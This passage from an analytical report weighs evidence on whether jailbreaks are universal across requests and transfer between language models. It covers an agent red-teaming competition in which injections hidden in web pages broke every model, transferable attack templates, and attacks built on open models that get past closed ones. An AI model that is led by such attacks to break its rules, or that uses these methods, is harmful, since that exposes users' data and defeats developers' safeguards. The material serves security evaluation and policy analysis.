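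The zeros don't rule out a successful attack. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to 0.3% of all such attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 attacks. The expert's failures make it unlikely that so many work, but they don't show that none do.

The scoring was also conservative. People who checked 600 replies found that the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would average only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably misses a smaller share when an attack is strong, since ten biology attacks passed on the older Grok 4.3.

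The largest gap is that Timm and colleagues left out every attack method that adjusts itself to the target's replies or internals, including GCG, because such searches cost too much to run at this scale. They write that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which are the ones that scored zero. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the results as a floor and warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

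The same experiment does provide evidence against the idea that a single attack is universal on every model. None of the hundreds of attacks that were universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two thousand people against 22 models

The best evidence on whether handwritten attacks carry over comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with AISI's sponsorship. The targets were AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a database or a shop's ordering system. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make an agent break its rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs.

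More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, which was enough to break every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Many of the rules applied only to one simulated job, so breaking them isn't comparable to extracting weapons instructions from a model with dedicated safeguards.

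The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Transfer was common but uneven:

- Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models carried over best.
- Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.
- The weakest models gave way to attacks made for many different models.

The first and last of these match Huang and colleagues' finding that the success of suffixes depended heavily on the target. They also mean that a single average transfer rate would be of little use, because it would depend on how many weak models the organisers had included.

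Most of the successful attacks were specific to one behaviour on one model, but some worked much more widely with small changes. One template that could hold almost any request worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours for three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% for both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The organisers call this "high universality". These rates are impressive for a single template, but it would fail the 75% test on all five models and would not win any prize that requires a full set of answers.

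A collection of attacks worked far better than any single one. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20–60% of behaviours. With 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke their rules on nearly all behaviours. The selection favoured attacks that had already worked on some of these models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, showed the same pattern. An attacker with a good collection of old jailbreaks may therefore not need to invent a new one for a new model.

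More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to the competition's attacks, and the scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance.

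## What should threat models and policy assume?

When one successful attack could do serious harm, a threat model should assume that somebody will find an attack that works on the model in use. It should assume that the same attack works on other models only if tests have shown that it does. Policy documents often conflate the two assumptions. At least three, two of them from US government agencies, treat it as settled that jailbreaks transfer between models, and all three rely on the 2023 suffix paper or a summary of it.

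### Plan for the worst attack or the likeliest one?

People who plan for the worst case start from the fact that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers also adapt once they know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. The researchers had good grounds for this, because they had got past seven of nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year.

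*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a similar dispute over a defence called Sabre. Its inventors had apparently argued that it was robust to the particular attacks they had run. The critics replied that "hundreds of papers already satisfy this goal". They also said that worst-case tests give the attacker full access to the model because a white-box attacker can compute gradients but can also ignore them, so a defence that survives a white-box attacker should survive a black-box one too.

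People who want realistic threat models reply that work on unlikely attacks takes effort away from stopping likely ones. In 2018, Gilmer and four colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on defences assumed an unrealistic attacker. Researchers were trying to stop alterations too faint to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system on which an attacker would need such faint changes. Somebody who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture, because the viewers don't mind.

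Nobody had broken the best-defended digit classifier of the time under the usual limit on the size of the change to an image. Altering the background of the images without any limit made it get every digit wrong. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled it, typically within about six tries.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also described Facebook's spam detection, in which an attacker has to get through several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale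 attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds.

NIST gives two examples involving the identity service ID.me. In the second half of 2020, the service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, with methods such as masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later got fake driver's licences past it by wearing wigs.

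More recent papers also support this position. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detection systems have large downsides and little benefit.

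The evidence about what attackers do is weak. An incident database contains only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful attack on a malware detector may look like an ordinary file. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same search strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best.

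### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree that attacks exist. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that any attack will succeed given enough resources. On the other side, Nicholas Carlini helped to break the seven defences, but Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems and look for assumptions that hold in practice. Ivan Evtimov, who worked on the stop-sign stickers, later joined the call to study whole systems instead of standalone models, in Evtimov, Cui and colleagues' *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note that researchers often study in isolation models that in practice are parts of larger systems.

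The real disagreement is over how to act when nobody knows how often attackers will turn up. A defence usually makes a model slightly worse on ordinary inputs. Let a be the accuracy it loses there, g the accuracy it gains on attacked inputs, and q the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

q > a / (a + g).

Gilmer and colleagues give an example in which a defence breaks even when attackers supply 7.1% of inputs. A firm that expects a smaller share would make fewer errors without the defence. This break-even point implies that the defence gains about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it loses on ordinary inputs.

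The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

q > a / (a + kg).

With k = 100, the break-even point in the same example falls from 7.1% to less than 0.1%, or about one input in 1,300. The two sides could therefore agree on every measurement and still reach opposite decisions, because one has in mind a spam filter and the other a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon.

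The gain g is also uncertain, because the 7.1% comes from a test with an attack that took only ten steps. A stronger attack would probably reduce the gain and so raise the break-even point. Even a cost-based decision therefore requires a worst-case test to estimate g.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's four colleagues on the paper, disagreed with the others' argument that a model with more errors overall is easier to attack. He replied that for security it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. An attack that works on most inputs (universality) and on many models (transfer) takes little effort per use, so more people will use it and q will rise. If each attack works on only one model, attackers have to search for a new one for every model.

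Researchers seldom measure that cost properly. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found only three that gave any cost in money. None counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used the fewest queries (320) but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first, so which attack appears to take less effort depends on whether one counts queries or time.

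The choice of threat model should probably depend on its purpose. Anyone who claims that a defence works should test it against the strongest attacker they can find, since others will rely on the claim. For dividing a security budget, the threat model should weigh how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do.

### One model or two?

Suppose a firm runs a chatbot that fails on 10% of the attacks it receives. The firm could add a model from another developer as a check, and answer a request only if both models accept it. The second model also fails on 10% of attacks. If p is the first model's failure rate, and t is the share of successful attacks on it that also beat the second, the pair fails on

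p × t

of all attacks. If the failures are independent, t is just the second model's own failure rate, and the pair fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If attacks transfer fully, t is 1 and the pair still fails on 10%, so the firm has paid for a second model and gained nothing.

| Share of successful attacks on the first model that also beat the second | Attacks that beat both | Different attacks needed for an even chance of success |
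|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% | 69 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 28 |
| 50% | 5% | 14 |
| 100% (full transfer) | 10% | 7 |

The last column assumes each new attack has an independent chance of success. Even in the best case, an attacker willing to try 69 attacks will probably get through, so the second model mainly delays attackers.

Whether a second model is worth its price depends on t, the share of successful attacks on the first model that also succeed on the second. Suppose the firm faces 1,000 attacks a year, 100 of them succeed against the first model, and each success costs the firm $1,000. With one model it loses $100,000 a year. A second model saves $90,000 of this if the models fail independently, $50,000 if half of the successful attacks transfer, and nothing if they all do. If the second model costs $60,000 a year, the firm should buy it only if t is below 40%.

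Using models from different developers does not guarantee a low t. In the retraining experiments with small language models, prompts that reliably broke one model also reliably broke another trained on different data 58.7% of the time. At that rate, the pair would fail on 5.9% of attacks, which is slightly closer to the result for full transfer than for independence. For two commercial models, t could be higher or lower, so the firm has to measure it on the pair it intends to use.

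An attack's success on a second model also depends on which model the attacker starts from. The best suffix built on Llama 2 worked on 80% of requests to Vicuna, but the best one built on Vicuna worked on only 2% of requests to Llama 2. A firm that tested the pair only with attacks built on Vicuna would find almost none that worked on both. But an attacker who started with Llama 2 would get past Vicuna most of the time, so Vicuna would add little protection.

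Testing with old attacks is not sufficient either, because an attacker who knows about both models can design one attack against both. In one experiment, jailbreaking eight vision-language models with a single image took no more steps than jailbreaking one. The experiment required white-box access, which outsiders don't have to most commercial models, but it suggests that a second model is a weaker check if its weights are published than if they are private.

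Secrecy may also help because attackers of image classifiers do better when their source model and the target are both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues therefore conclude that simply revealing which kind a firm uses can sometimes damage its security, and that a mixture of defences works better if outsiders don't know about it. They also accept that security shouldn't depend on secrecy alone, since secrets leak.

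The check also leads to more wrongful refusals for ordinary users. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, and the two make these mistakes independently, the pair refuses 9.75%. Two models that make different mistakes are better at catching attacks, but they also refuse more harmless requests.

NIST warns of the same problem in chatbots, where the separate detectors that many developers run "may have correlated failures" with the model they monitor. NIST does not estimate the correlation, and a figure for one detector and model would be of little use for a different pair.

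### Do open models expose closed ones?

Anyone can compute gradients on an open-weight model, so publishing its parameters might help attackers break closed models as well. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, where they recommended that developers not release the weights of some future models, at least at first. They described two other ways open weights would help people misuse AI. Users can remove safety filters, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion requires deleting a single line of code, and they can retrain a model for harmful purposes.

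Only the argument about closed models depends on transfer, and Seger and colleagues cite only the 2023 suffix paper for it. They write that the suffixes "will reliably cause the model to obey commands" and that the method also works on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. They give no success rates, so readers wouldn't know that the suffixes had almost always failed on Claude 2. They also name LLaMA-2 as a source of the transferred attack, a mistake the Center for AI Safety's newsletter had also made.

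In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, repeated the claim in a report on models with widely available weights. In the section *Public Safety*, NTIA writes that experiments on open models can reveal new ways to exploit proprietary ones. To support this, it states in a footnote that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 "works on other LLMs, such as GPT-4 and Claude", citing only Seger and colleagues. The critique that found poor transfer to many open models had been online for three months by then.

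So the official statement rests on a summary of a single experiment, and that summary omitted the success rates. The footnote probably did little harm, because NTIA's report recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not mandate restrictions, according to the agency's own summary (NTIA, 2024). The law firm Akin Gump explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the agency had looked at marginal risk, meaning the risks specific to open weights rather than those of AI in general.

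The retests contradict the claim that GCG suffixes work "reliably", since they seldom worked on models with thorough safety training. But other results better support the basic idea that open models can help people attack closed ones. A string built on the open model Llama 3 with the newer IRIS method got past GPT-4o about half the time, and image alterations built on open CLIP models usually misled commercial models. The success rate depends on the method and the target.

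This still doesn't show that withholding one more model would protect the closed ones. Llama 3 and CLIP are already on many people's computers, so attackers can keep using them. Attackers can also write jailbreaks with only access to the chatbot, and Seger and colleagues themselves cite evidence that jailbreaks were spreading among cyber criminals on online forums.

The argument is strongest for closely related models. Image jailbreaks that failed on most vision-language models partly worked on near-copies of the source model, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses in the competition on AI agents. A company that publishes a smaller version of its closed model may therefore give attackers a much better source model. The company could check this before release by building attacks on the open version and trying them on the closed one.

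The case for restricting open weights doesn't depend on whether attacks transfer to other models, because people can remove an open model's filters or retrain it without any transfer. A policymaker who thinks those risks are serious enough to justify restrictions doesn't need the claim that attacks transfer to GPT-4 and Claude. Otherwise, the policymaker should check the success rates before relying on that claim.

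### What the official texts assume

NIST's 2025 taxonomy has the clearest wording of the difference between universal and transferable attacks. In its discussion of chatbots, it calls an attack universal if it affects a model "on a range of separate queries" and transferable if it affects models other than the one it was found on. Much of the press coverage left out this distinction.

A page later, though, NIST treats transfer as a fact. It writes that because universal triggers transfer to other models, open-weight models are a feasible route for attacks on closed systems, and it cites only the 2023 suffix paper. "Feasible" fairly describes what that paper showed, but NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025, almost a year after the critique, and does not mention how uneven the results had been. In the section on images, NIST similarly writes that universal perturbations "generalize across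 deep network architectures", without mentioning that the patterns changed 52% of labels on average on networks they weren't built for.

NIST's practical advice is sounder, partly because none of it depends on transfer. NIST warns that tests may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, money or luck would find. It also suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can reach it. A firm that follows this advice would, for example, prevent a customer-service chatbot from opening other customers' records, whatever anyone persuades it to say. This is worst-case planning, but it often costs little enough to be acceptable even to people who object to planning for the worst case.

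In Europe, the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a separate chapter on safety and security. The chairs who led its drafting describe the chapter, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, as one way to comply with a subset of the duties in the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models against foreseeable harms. This makes each developer responsible for testing and securing its own models, so a company can't substitute a competitor's good result for its own test. That approach fits the evidence that each system tends to have its own jailbreaks.

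US policy became more cautious during 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a June executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum from the same month. A month earlier, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) notes that the companies may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then learn the worst-case harm a model could do if a jailbreak succeeded, without first having to find one, but these tests can't show how hard the safeguards are to break.

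In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan yet to publish the details, and Nolan's (2026) headline was *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. If the framework includes a rule about universal jailbreaks, outsiders can't tell whether "universal" means one fixed prompt, any method that works on most questions, or an attack that works on several companies' models. Whether a given attack counts could depend on which definition the rule uses.

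Companies also make their own rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Release therefore depends on the protection around a model as well as on its training. The filters are specific to Anthropic's products, so evidence that they work would have to come from attacks on those products.

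### Which claim matters for which decision?

A regulator, a car maker and a firm buying a chatbot may all ask whether an attack is "universal" but need different answers. The table lists each sense of the word with a decision that depends on it and the test that would justify relying on a claim in that sense. Any success rate from these tests also needs basic details, such as the scoring rule and the number of attempts.

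| Claim | Decision it bears on | Test that would justify relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed attack works on most inputs to a given model | How urgently the developer must respond when somebody publishes the attack | Try the unchanged attack on new, distinct requests and subtract the success rate without it |
| An attack built on one model works on another | Whether to pay for a second model as a check, or to publish a close relative of a closed model | Measure transfer between those two models in both directions, and include attacks built on both at once |
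| One attack works on every model | Whether a failure in one company's product justifies a warning about all of them | Try the same attack on a varied sample that includes the most resistant models; a single clear failure refutes the claim |
| Every model has some attack that works on it | Whether to limit what a model can reach and do, in case somebody breaks it | No finite test can prove it; skilled testers should search each system and report their hours, but where the possible harm is severe, assume it is true |
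| The attack works in real conditions | Whether a laboratory result justifies a recall, a road-safety rule or a delayed launch | Attack the complete product, with its filters, sensors and other safeguards switched on |
| The attack survives updates | How long an approval or audit should remain valid | Repeat the old attacks after each update and search for new ones |
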